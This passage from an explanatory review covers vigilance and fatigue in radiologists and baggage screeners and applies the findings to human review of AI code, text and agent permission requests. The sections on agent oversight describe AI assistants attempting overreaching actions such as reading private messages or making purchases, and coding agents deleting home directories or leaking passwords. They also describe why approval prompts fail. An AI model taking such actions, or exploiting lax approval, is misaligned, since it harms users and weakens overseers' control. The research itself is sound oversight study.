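| 200th | 3.6 | 84.8% | 3.8% | 2.8 | 0.37 |
| 300th | 3.4 | 82.4% | 3.2% | 2.8 | 0.46 |

The radiologists missed more cancers as they went on, but their ability to tell cancer from non-cancer (d') barely changed. A stricter criterion for flagging a case would by itself account for nearly all the extra misses. Median reading time also fell, from 35 seconds at the 10th case to 23 at the 150th, and Backmann and colleagues estimate that faster reading accounted for 17% of the fall in cancers found.

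Some of the fall may come from the order of cases, because Norwegian radiologists can change it and colleagues sometimes warn them about suspicious cases. Radiologists found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three positions, almost twice the rate after the 66th position. Backmann and colleagues left the first three positions out of the adjusted figures, but if radiologists also moved some suspicious cases to the fifth or tenth position, fewer cancers would remain later in the session. The hit rates are also too high throughout, because the study counted a miss only when the other radiologist had flagged the cancer, which leaves out cancers that both missed.

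The English and Norwegian results may not conflict. The rate of cancers found in the Norwegian study fell by 10% between the 10th and 200th positions, which is well within the English interval. The English false alarm rate fell from 4.7% in the first 30 cases of a working day to 3.5% after the 90th. If readers began by catching 80% of cancers and d' stayed the same, the change in criterion that would explain this drop would also reduce their hit rate to about 76%. The English study could easily have failed to detect a difference that small.

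Whether this drift is harmful depends on how bad each kind of error is. Between the 10th and 200th positions, Norwegian radiologists raised about 15 fewer false alarms and found 0.4 fewer cancers per 1,000 readings, or roughly 40 false alarms avoided for each cancer missed. The drift would do more harm than good if a missed cancer is 80 times as bad as a false alarm. But double reading reduces the harm from both errors, since the second radiologist can catch the cancer and a consensus meeting can dismiss a false alarm before anyone recalls the woman.

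### Baggage screeners and breaks

Buser and colleagues tested longer X-ray screening sessions at an international airport over four months. Nineteen screeners kept to the usual sessions of about 20 minutes, while another 22 could inspect bags for up to 60 minutes and stop earlier if they felt tired. The researchers measured detection with software that inserts images of weapons and other threats into X-rays of real bags.

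The two groups detected almost the same share of these threats, 85.7% with short sessions and 85.5% with long ones. In the long sessions, the hit rate declined over time only when screeners were inspecting many bags per minute, as they were for about 15% of the images. Screeners also worked faster and rejected slightly fewer bags as time went on, whatever the pace.

This pattern counts against underload theory, which predicts the steepest decline when there is little to do. It fits Rubinstein's idea of saving effort better than depleted resources, because screeners sped up. However, Buser and colleagues measured pace by how many bags each screener inspected per minute, so a screener who hurried would count as having a high workload even if no queue was building up. The long sessions also lasted only 35 minutes on average, so the study provides much less evidence about a full hour.

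In an earlier study of airport data by Meuter and Lacherez (2016), the miss rate likewise held steady at a slow pace. When screeners inspected more than 5.4 images per minute, it rose from 6% to 8% after 20 minutes and 13% after 30.

Breaks have not reliably improved detection in these studies. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had professional screeners do a simulated task for 60 minutes, either without stopping or with a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes. Detection did not decline in either group, although the screeners who worked continuously reported more distress. Chavaillaz and colleagues (2019) compared three break schedules among novices, including one that let people rest when they liked, and found no difference in performance.

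Rest seems to help more when the work is difficult and fast-paced. *Restoration of Attention by Rest in a Multitasking World* (2022) describes experiments on mental arithmetic in which the benefit of breaks grew with time on task and was larger for difficult problems. Breaks mainly prevented occasional lapses.

Fifteen of the screeners with long sessions answered a survey. Their preferences varied, but on average they found it hard to continue after 39 minutes and considered 32 minutes ideal. Differences between individual screeners explained far more of the variation in hit rates than time and pace did, which is a reason to let people choose when to stop.

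### Long days and lost sleep

There is stronger evidence that radiologists make more mistakes after a full day's work or a night without sleep. *Fatigue in radiology* (Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, 2019) reviews several experiments in which radiologists read test cases before and after their normal work. In one, 40 radiologists and trainees looked for broken bones. Their area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination, fell from 0.885 before a day's work to 0.852 afterwards.

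The same research group then tested searches for lung nodules. In *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?*, Krupinski, Berbaum and Caldwell report that accuracy again fell after a day of clinical reading, while search time did not change. According to Taylor-Phillips and Stinton, the fall was significant only among trainees, whose accuracy dropped from 79% to 75%. In a third experiment, on patients with multiple injuries, radiologists who had worked for eight hours were as good at finding major fractures as a comparison group who had not.

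A night shift had a larger effect. Twelve radiologists read bone X-rays once during a normal day and once the morning after working overnight, and the area under the curve fell from 0.926 to 0.806. A stricter criterion can't explain this fall, so the radiologists were less able to tell broken bones from healthy ones after the night shift.

Hospital records mostly suggest that errors become more common later in a shift. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton describe a study of trainees on shifts of more than 10 hours, in which 2% of reports from the last two hours needed a major correction, compared with 1% of earlier reports. Across 2.9 million examinations, major errors were more common on longer or busier shifts and in the later part of a shift. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (2025) cites evidence that radiologists' errors peak between 10 and 12 hours into a shift.

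The size of the effect varies by type of scan. In the same review, major error rates for X-rays, ultrasound and ordinary CT were 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight, a difference of one case in 10,000. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, the rates were 0.15% and 0.23%. Patients who need a scan at night may be more seriously ill, so some of the difference could come from harder cases.

Good schedules may prevent much of the harm. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* (2025) found no more corrections at night than by day in an emergency department. The radiologists there handled about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 by day, worked at most 12 hours at a time, and had 24 hours of rest before a night shift. The study can't show which of these conditions mattered.

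### Why the findings differ

The clock test and the breast screening programme both required people to look for rare targets for two hours. But Mackworth's observers had only a moment to notice each double jump, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader makes a decision. If someone's attention lapses for five seconds every minute, they will miss about one in 12 signals on the clock for that reason alone, but they can look at a mammogram again when their attention returns.

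Self-pacing also protects readers because they can spend longer on a difficult case, pause after it, or end the session. The steepest declines in the studies above came from radiologists who watched CT images at a fixed scrolling speed and baggage screeners who worked at a high pace. Both groups had less opportunity to adjust their pace or stop.

Motivation probably matters too. Experts in a screening programme know that a patient may die if they miss a cancer, while laboratory volunteers know that their mistakes have no consequences. The English readers also examine at least 5,000 women a year and have their results audited regularly. However, motivation and experience don't prevent every kind of decline, since the night-shift study found one in a group of qualified radiologists and trainees.

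These explanations are plausible, but no experiment on mammograms has tested them separately. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention the psychologist Peter Hancock's more radical view that the vigilance decrement is caused entirely by the conditions researchers create to measure it. The baggage data from real airports make that hard to accept, although the decline there occurred only in busy periods.

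### Which kind of task is AI review?

Reviewing an AI system's answers, documents or code is more like reading mammograms than watching a radar screen, because the output stays in place and reviewers can usually read at their own speed, go back and take breaks. A reviewer who is rested and free to stop should therefore not expect to get sharply worse at telling flawed outputs from sound ones after 30 minutes. A gradual drift towards accepting more outputs seems more likely, especially if most of them are sound.

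Supervising an AI agent as it works can be much closer to Mackworth's task. If commands scroll past and a supervisor must stop a harmful one before it runs, they may miss it during a brief lapse of attention. Requiring the agent to wait for permission removes this problem, though people may then approve commands without reading them. Labelling or moderating content against an hourly quota is more like baggage screening at a busy airport, because reviewers can't slow down when they get tired.

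Reviewers of AI outputs may also lack some of the protection that breast screening experts have. Code review can place heavy demands on memory because reviewers have to remember what one part of a program does while reading another. Crowd workers may care little about the result, and many reviewers never learn what they missed.

Speeding up may also do more harm when reviewing AI text than when reading mammograms. Mammogram readers in England were working about 25% faster by the end of their sessions without a clear loss of detection, perhaps because experts can sense that a mammogram is abnormal within a fraction of a second. Many flaws in AI text give no such visible sign, and a reviewer in a hurry may skip the checks that would reveal them.

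No published study appears to have measured whether people catch fewer flaws in AI outputs as a session goes on. Two studies from 2026 tracked people over a series of AI-written texts, but the participants judged who or what had written each text.

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, showed people short news items and asked whether a person or a machine had written each one, and whether the news was genuine or fake. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items and declined after about 30, when people increasingly called items fake. Loth and colleagues attribute the decline to fatigue.

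The data give little support for a limit of 30 items. Half the participants judged 12 items or fewer, so the later figures come from a small and unusually persistent group. Participants also could not reliably tell human from machine writing, and about 98% of the items were machine-written. The published totals are inconsistent too. If 1,054 people each judged at least five items, they would have produced over 5,000 judgments, but the paper reports 2,318. If the shift towards "fake" is real, it is the opposite of the drift among radiologists, who flagged less as they went on.

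Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, found no change over time. 251 judges compared pairs of opinion pieces and chose the one they thought a human had written. Both writers in each pair had access to a chatbot, but only one had been warned that software would check for AI use. Judges chose the unwarned writer's piece in 45.87% of early pairs, 45.74% of middle pairs and 46.03% of late pairs.

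That result is steady, but the sessions were very short. Judges made about eight of the 1,999 comparisons each, so the early, middle and late parts of a session contained fewer than three pairs apiece on average. In three quarters of the comparisons, judges read only a 150-word preview of each text. Few of them can have worked long enough to become tired. Both writers could also use AI, so there was often no correct answer.

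## What happens when there is too much to review

In the studies of long sessions, people looked at every item. A reviewer who has more AI outputs than they have time to read may approve some without opening them, and better training or tools can't help them find flaws in those outputs.

Suppose reviewers properly check a share r of the flawed outputs and catch a share h of those they check. Their overall hit rate is then

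H = r × h

Reviewers who catch 80% of the flaws in the outputs they check will miss 20% of all flaws if they check everything. If the workload doubles and they only have time to check a random half of it, they will miss 60%. Training that raised their catch rate to 90% would reduce this only to 55%. Reviewers who can guess which outputs are risky will miss fewer flaws, because the half they check will contain more than half of the flaws.

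### One company's review queue

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes at this company from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written.

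The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. Changes also became longer, with the median rising from 35 lines to 61. Review changed as follows:

| Share of proposed changes with | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
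| Only human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages don't show that the amount of human review increased. Of every 100 changes in early 2025, human reviewers commented on about 39 and silently approved 50, while the other 11 had no human review. By the end, there were 310 changes for every 100 in early 2025. Reviewers commented on about 65 of the 310 and silently approved nearly 150, while about 100 had no human review, roughly nine times as many as before.

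The median reviewer continued to comment on about three changes a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. One would expect this if people have a fixed amount of time for careful review and deal with the rest quickly. But a silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the change, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write.

Careful review also became slower. Among changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth used to take at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up because work bypassed human reviewers, not because they reviewed each change faster.

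The researchers compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-written changes were as likely as others to get a human review. The AI-written changes also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. Lighter review therefore seems to have affected all the code, not AI-written code in particular.

### What flat reverts can and can't show

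The share of changes that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly, though it should have risen if reviewers were letting more flaws through. After the researchers adjusted for how busy the developers were, bug fixes soon after a merge were no more common for AI-written changes than for others.

Perhaps few flaws were getting past review. The AI reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the comments people no longer had time to write may have been mostly about style. But reverts are a coarse measure, because someone has to notice a flaw before they can undo the change, and they may notice it months later or repair it with a new change instead. Developers may also have given AI the safer tasks.

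Bug-fix changes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level at the amount of AI use seen in April 2026, while changes of all kinds rose to 1.8 times. Without the company's records of reported bugs, He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

The test of follow-up fixes is weaker than it looks. After 45.5% of changes, the author opened a bug fix in the same repository within a week, whether or not the fix was related to the change. The figure was 5.3 percentage points higher for AI-written changes, but authors were also 4.8 points more likely to open a change that added a feature, which suggests they were simply busier. In the researchers' model, the gap between the two effects was 0.3 points (p = 0.78). That p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −1.8 to 2.4 points, so the test could have missed two additional flawed changes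 in every hundred.

Also, the study compared AI-written changes with others merged in the same period, and both were about equally likely to get a human review. If lighter review let more flaws through in both groups, the difference between them would stay at zero. Only the revert rate compares the company before and after review became lighter. He and colleagues treat their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality and say they can't rule out hidden costs. That seems right, though the results don't show how many flaws the reviewers missed.

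### Comments as a measure of attention

Open-source projects show a similar shift across a wider range of software. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) compared changes merged by 224 organisations that work on AI in early 2024 with those merged in the three quarters to June 2026. They wanted to know whether people still understand what AI writes for them, and they propose that auditors question developers about that work.

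About 80% of changes without detectable AI use had a formal review by another person, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, so it probably comes from a minority of prolific ones. Among 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in a quarter, mostly with automation, the review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%, though only to about 40% in repositories that were active throughout.

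Comments fell much further relative to the amount of code. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-written changes as they had on code in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Those other changes probably include some AI-written code, because the researchers could identify AI use only where it left a trace.

Reviewers may still have written about as many comments for each contributor as before, or somewhat more. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code than in early 2024, or 2.8 times as much, and multiplying 2.8 by 36% and by 46% gives 1.0 and 1.3. The estimate is rough because it combines a median with an average over all reviewed code, but it resembles the pattern at the company, where the typical reviewer's commented reviews stayed constant while the code piled up.

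The rate of comments per line can also fall for reasons unrelated to attention. AI tools may write longer code for the same job, and a thousand lines of routine tests give a reviewer little to discuss. Code with fewer mistakes should also attract fewer comments. And a comment about a variable's name doesn't show that the reviewer checked whether the program works. Bodkin and colleagues accept that neither falling nor stable measures of this kind prove how well people understand the code.

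The content of comments matters as well. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared 9,616 changes written by AI agents with 5,574 written by people in the same repositories. A person had visibly taken part in the review of 30.1% of the AI-written changes and 30.8% of the human-written ones. That looks like equal oversight, but the reviews were quite different:

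| | AI-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed changes with only human reviewers | 8% | 25% |
| Human comments that gave instructions to an AI agent | 26% | 2% |
| Human comments classed as direct review | 66% | 94% |

A comment telling an agent to fix a failed test counts as human participation, although the person who wrote it may not have read the code. Even the comments in the last row include brief remarks such as "done" and "thanks". But maintainers who inspected a change and approved it without comment are not counted in these data. Duma and colleagues found human participation in only about 30% of changes, while Bodkin and colleagues, who included silent approvals, found human reviews for about 80%. The gap is partly due to this difference in counting, and the two studies also covered different projects.

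### Approving an agent's actions

Reviewing an agent's request for permission takes little time, but an agent can make hundreds of requests in a session and often can't continue until it gets an answer. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 people who use such agents for software work. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skim them and 21% that they approve by default; respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

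These are people's own accounts, and those who approve without reading may not like to admit it. But about 77% said they look more closely when an agent wants to change or delete something or gain extra privileges, which is a sensible priority.

The 97% approval rate Anthropic reports for Claude Code's prompts is up from the earlier 93% that Salerno and colleagues cite. The rise could mean that users read less, or that the agent now asks for fewer things worth refusing. According to the blog Hyrax, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests they do read the plans. But users can reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, while a request to run one command gives them less to disagree with.

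Hyrax also relays a result from Anthropic's experiment, in which each tester saw one dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more prompts. Even second-hand company data are worth reporting here because there is no published research on such a decline. But the early and late figures come from different testers, and those who had already answered 50 prompts may have had different tasks or habits from the start.

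### An experiment with overreaching actions

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) measured both kinds of error. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

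One group decided on every action. For the second group, an AI model had already allowed eight harmless actions, so participants decided on only the other ten, which included all seven that overreached. The third group first set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could choose to allow such actions, never allow them or be asked each time.

| How the system handled permissions | Prompts for overreaching actions | Approved |
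|---|---|---|
| Participant decides on every action | 238 | 40.3% |
| AI model screens actions first | 308 | 46.1% |
| Participant sets rules in advance | 199 | 66.8% |

Not all these approvals were oversights. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have thought it helpful. Without that action, the approval rates are 32%, 40% and 61%. The group with rules provides better evidence of careless approval. Participants in that group approved 24 of 56 actions that they had said before the task they would never allow. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the details.

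The participants who decided on every action refused about 60% of the overreaching actions and only 6% of the necessary ones (d' of about 1.8, c of about 0.7), so they were not clicking at random. They spent about eight seconds per action on average. They did far better than Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, but their conditions favoured detection. They saw only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and they should have refused more than a third of the actions.

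Yan warns against concluding that setting rules made people approve more. Participants in the group with rules saw a prompt only if they had chosen to be asked, so the 66.8% leaves out the stricter choices of those who had chosen "never". The analysis of approvals was also exploratory, and the three designs differed in several ways at once. Yan also recruited more people for the group with rules after random assignment had ended.

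Counting all overreaching actions, whether or not they led to a prompt, avoids the problem of missing prompts. In the group with rules, 148 of 245 (60%) went ahead, still well above the 40% in the group that decided on everything. Among the participants assigned at random, the group with rules also blocked fewer overreaching actions, by 25 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 40). So the design as a whole probably protected people less, though the experiment can't show why. Participants in all three groups felt they had a lot of control.

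### When reading the prompt is not enough

User reports show what can happen when an approval goes wrong. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing people's files, such as by deleting a home directory or leaking passwords. Some described weaknesses that had not yet harmed anyone. The researchers judged that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290.

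In 80 of these cases, the user had allowed actions to go ahead without individual approval, for instance by switching on what programmers call "YOLO mode". In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt contained too little information for the user to make a good decision. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the file may contain any instructions, so even a user who reads the whole prompt can't see the danger.

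The reports can't show how often either problem occurs, because people are more likely to post about a wiped disk than about a session that went well, and nobody knows how many sessions ran without approval. They do show that permission prompts also fail for reasons other than users not looking at them. According to Zhong and colleagues, excessive prompts and uninformative prompts reinforce each other, because users who have to answer many requests they can't judge tend to start allowing everything.

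### Why paying for vigilance gets more expensive

A company might try to solve the problem by paying reviewers for good results. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that this becomes more expensive as AI improves, according to the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton. They call this the human–AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) sets out a formal version of the argument.

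In the model, an AI output is wrong with probability p. A reviewer who puts in effort e catches an error with probability q(e), and the effort costs them c(e) in time and trouble. The final output is therefore wrong with probability p × [1 − q(e)]. The company can't see the effort, so it pays according to whether the final output is right. Suppose it pays a bonus b for each correct output and nothing for a wrong one. The reviewer then chooses the effort that maximises

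b × {1 − p × [1 − q(e)]} − c(e)

They will add effort until a little more of it costs as much as it earns. Writing q′ and c′ for the rates at which detection and cost rise with effort, this happens when b × p × q′(e) = c′(e), so the bonus needed for a given level of effort is

b = c′(e) / [p × q′(e)]

Since p is in the denominator, the bonus has to double whenever errors become half as common. The reviewer's effort makes a difference only when the AI is wrong, so when errors are rare, someone who approves everything unread will still collect nearly all the bonuses.

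Suppose a check costs the reviewer $1 of effort and catches 80% of errors. If p is the chance that an output contains an error, checking raises the reviewer's chance of a bonus by 0.8 × p, so it is worth the effort only if the bonus is at least $1 / (0.8 × p). The company has to pay this bonus on almost every output, because almost every output is correct. The last column shows how much a missed error must cost the company before paying the bonus is better than accepting the AI's work unchecked.

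| AI outputs with an error | Bonus needed per correct output | Paying is worthwhile if a missed error costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $12.50 | about $150 |
| 1% | $125 | about $15,600 |
| 0.1% | $1,250 | about $1.6 million |

At a 1% error rate, a $1 check pays for itself once a missed error costs more than $125. If an error costs $5,000, checking would save far more than it costs, yet the company would lose money by paying the bonus. According to Knowledge at Wharton, companies in this position may delay adopting better AI, accept its occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

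The result depends on strong assumptions. Reviewers in the model respond only to pay and effort, but real reviewers may also check carefully out of professional pride, concern for the people affected or fear of losing their jobs. The model assumes that the company can't observe effort at all. In practice, the company may be able to see whether a reviewer opened a file or ran a test, though not how carefully they thought about it. The model also assumes that the company eventually learns which outputs were wrong. If it often doesn't, a bonus for accuracy gives reviewers even less reason to check.

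The company could pay less if it could fine reviewers for missing errors. In the example with 1% errors, it could pay $1.25 for each output and fine the reviewer $125 for each error they miss. A reviewer who checks would lose an average of 25 cents per output in fines, so the company would pay only $1 on balance, and the reviewer would have the same incentive as with the bonus. But one missed error would cost the reviewer the pay for 100 outputs, which few people would accept. The cost in the table is high because it assumes that the company can't impose such fines.

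The model does not directly describe the software company, which did not tie reviewers' pay to accuracy. But the company's public target was the number of merged changes, which gave engineers a reason to write more code and no direct reward for examining a colleague's work closely.

Checking becomes cheaper if people can tell where the AI is likely to fail. Suppose that 1% of all outputs are wrong, but all the errors fall within a recognisable tenth of the outputs. The error rate in that tenth is then 10%, so a bonus of $12.50 is enough, and the company needs to pay it only for those outputs. Its average cost per output falls from about $125 to about $1.20.

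## How an AI assistant's marks and advice change what reviewers catch

A second automated system can often suggest where reviewers who are short of time should look. Radiologists have long used computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on a scan. Language models now do something similar for text and code by listing suspected errors or giving a verdict on the whole output.

When an AI assistant correctly marks a flaw, reviewers are more likely to catch it. But when the mark is in the wrong place or missing, reviewers may be less likely to find the flaw than if they had no assistant. This is a form of automation bias, in which people rely on an automated system's advice, or the lack of it, instead of checking for themselves.

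### Marks in the wrong place

Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, measured both effects. They asked 163 people to look for a T among Ls on a cloudy background that imitated breast tissue. A third of the displays contained a T. One group saw no marks. The other two groups saw a red circle on every display with a T, but the circle surrounded the T 75% of the time in one group and 25% of the time in the other. These two groups also saw a circle around an L on half of the displays without a T.

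| Group | Hit rate, T circled | Hit rate, circle elsewhere | Overall hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No circles | – | – | 63% |
| Circle on the T 75% of the time | 89% | 42% | 78% |
| Circle on the T 25% of the time | 84% | 62% | 67% |

The reliable circles helped overall, but people who had them missed far more targets when the circle was in the wrong place. They also stopped searching sooner, much as searchers do after finding a first target. On displays with a circle but no T, they answered in 3.3 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds for the group without circles. The unreliable circles did not have this effect.

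Some of this early quitting was reasonable. In the group with reliable circles, 1/12 of all displays had a T outside the circle (1/3 × 1/4), and 1/3 had a circle but no T (2/3 × 1/2). Someone who saw a circle around an L therefore had a 20% chance of finding a T elsewhere, lower than the 33% chance on a display in the group without circles. With unreliable circles, the chance was 43%. Participants' own estimates averaged 23% and 37%, so they had roughly understood the difference. (Moher and colleagues give the correct answers as 12.5% and 37.5%, but these are shares of all displays with a circle, including those where it surrounded the T.)

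### When no warning appears

That experiment never put a T in a display without a circle, so it can't show what happens when an aid overlooks a target altogether. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) tested this with 152 people recruited from a university panel, who searched mammograms for cancers. Each person saw 300 images, and the researchers had inserted a cancer into 30 of them. A message beside the image warned of cancer for 20 of these 30 images and for 90 of the 270 healthy ones.

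The researchers tried four sets of messages, each with a different group of people. The warning was either "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". On images without a warning, two groups saw no message, and the other two saw "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

Overall, people missed more cancers when there was no warning. This difference was larger in the groups that saw a message on every image, and those groups also missed more cancers in total. The group that saw "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the others missed the fewest. False alarms did not differ reliably between the groups. Participants confirmed every answer with a second key press, so hasty responses probably don't explain the misses.

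The experiment gives better evidence that wording matters than that this particular wording is best. Each of the four groups had fewer than 40 people, and the evidence for an overall difference in misses was only moderately convincing (p = 0.02). It is also unclear why people who saw "Cancer Likely" only on suspicious images missed more cancers with the warning than without it. The experiment had no comparison group that saw no messages. Still, the results are a reason to be wary of labels such as "no problems found" on AI outputs, which could discourage reviewers from looking.

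Before any message, the odds of cancer were 1 to 9. A warning doubled them to 2 to 9, and the absence of a warning halved them to 1 to 18. The ideal criterion is c = ln(β)/d', so to rely on the messages as much as they warrant, a reviewer should lower c by ln(2)/d' after a warning and raise it by the same amount without one. For a reviewer with a d' of 2, each shift is 0.35.

The table shows the results if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm and the software's errors are unrelated to the reviewer's. The nine-to-one ratio makes the ideal c zero without the software.

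| Images | Cancers missed | Healthy images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All images, without software | 16% | 16% |
| Images with a warning | 9% | 26% |
| Images without a warning | 26% | 9% |
| All images, with software | 14.5% | 14.5% |

This ideal reviewer makes fewer errors of both kinds overall with the software, but misses many more of the cancers that the software fails to flag. Extra misses where an aid is wrong therefore don't by themselves prove that reviewers trust it too much. Reviewers trust an aid too much if they shift their criterion further than its accuracy justifies, or if they stop looking when it gives no warning.

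### Experienced readers and overlooked cancers

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Radiology*, July 2026) reports a study of ten readers from the English breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They examined 60 mammograms without AI, then examined the same ones six weeks later with marks from a commercial system. The system had missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked healthy tissue as suspicious in another 14.

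For the 14 overlooked cancers, the median hit rate was 71% (about 10 cancers) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes the unaided rate as "32 percent higher", but it was 32 percentage points higher, or 82% in relative terms.

Eye tracking showed that when the AI had overlooked a cancer, readers fixated on slightly fewer places per second (0.44) than in the unaided round (0.47). Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort. But a 6% fall seems small compared with the drop in the hit rate, which almost halved. Readers may also have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the AI hadn't marked them.

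In healthy cases where the AI had marked tissue, the median false alarm rate fell from 79% to 61%, although false marks might be expected to raise it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy case that six of the ten readers flagged without AI, but only two flagged after seeing three false marks. The system had given those marks suspicion scores of 35% or less, which may have reassured the readers.

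Another possibility is that readers were stricter in the second round. Everyone did the unaided round first, so the study can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of order. The fall in false alarms corresponds to a rise in c of about 0.5. If the same rise applied to the overlooked cancers, it would lower the hit rate from 71% to 51%, and the missing marks would explain only 12 of the 32 points. This is a rough calculation from medians on two different sets of images, but it shows why 32 points may overstate the harm from the AI's errors.

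The AI was also wrong in almost half of the 60 cases, far more often than a useful system would be, and the readers had little experience working with AI. People used to an accurate system might trust it more. Training seems to help, though not completely. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which misleading advice nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage trainees on malignant cases, while advanced trainees did as well as before.

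### Does it matter that the advice comes from an AI?

People can be misled by a colleague's opinion as well as by a machine's. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) compared the two by showing each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10 and asking what grade it deserved. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or an AI system and changed nothing else between the two groups. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could work out that the fair grade was 8 in one version of the exercise and 2 in the other.

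When teachers saw a grade of 5 that was too harsh, their own grades were on average 1.38 points from the fair one if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. Leaving the grade unchanged would have put them 3 points away, so both groups corrected only about half of the error. The difference between the groups was 0.20 points, or 14% of the 1.38-point gap. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of that gap.

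When the grade was too generous, the AI label made no clear difference (−0.11 points, 95% interval −0.63 to 0.41). That interval includes the effect found for harsh grades, although an analysis that combined the two versions found a significant difference between them.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted the harsh AI grades because they thought the AI was competent. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human grader, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. The researchers asked for these ratings only after the teachers had chosen their own grades.

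Radiologists showed the opposite tendency in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. Second readers were better at overturning a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI than from a person, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% compared with 85.0%) because the AI's first opinions included more false alarms. People evidently don't defer to machines in every setting, but neither study shows which conditions determine whether they do.

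### How an aid can help overall and still cause misses

Whether an aid reduces the total number of misses depends on how often it fails to mark a flaw. Let m be the share of flaws it fails to mark, g the rise in the hit rate for marked flaws, and l the fall for unmarked ones. The overall hit rate changes by

(1 − m) × g − m × l

In the experiment with reliable circles, the circles missed 25% of targets. The hit rate rose by 26 percentage points for circled targets and fell by 21 for the rest, a net gain of about 14 points. In breast screening, if an AI overlooks 10% of cancers and readers' hit rate for these falls by the full 32 points, the overall hit rate drops by only 3.2 points. A 4-point gain on the other 90% of cancers would more than offset that.

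The remaining misses are then concentrated where the aid fails. In the circle experiment, the circle was in the wrong place for only a quarter of the targets, but those targets made up almost two thirds of the misses. A more accurate aid has a smaller m, but it may also have a larger l because people trust it more. In the group with unreliable circles, l was only about one point.

Older computer-aided detection often failed to produce a net gain. Patterson and Kunar cite a large study across several screening centres that found no improvement in performance. The best evidence that modern systems do better comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and marked suspicious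 areas for them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results. The detection rates below come from a separate analysis of the trial, summarised by Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
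| Cancers that appeared later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

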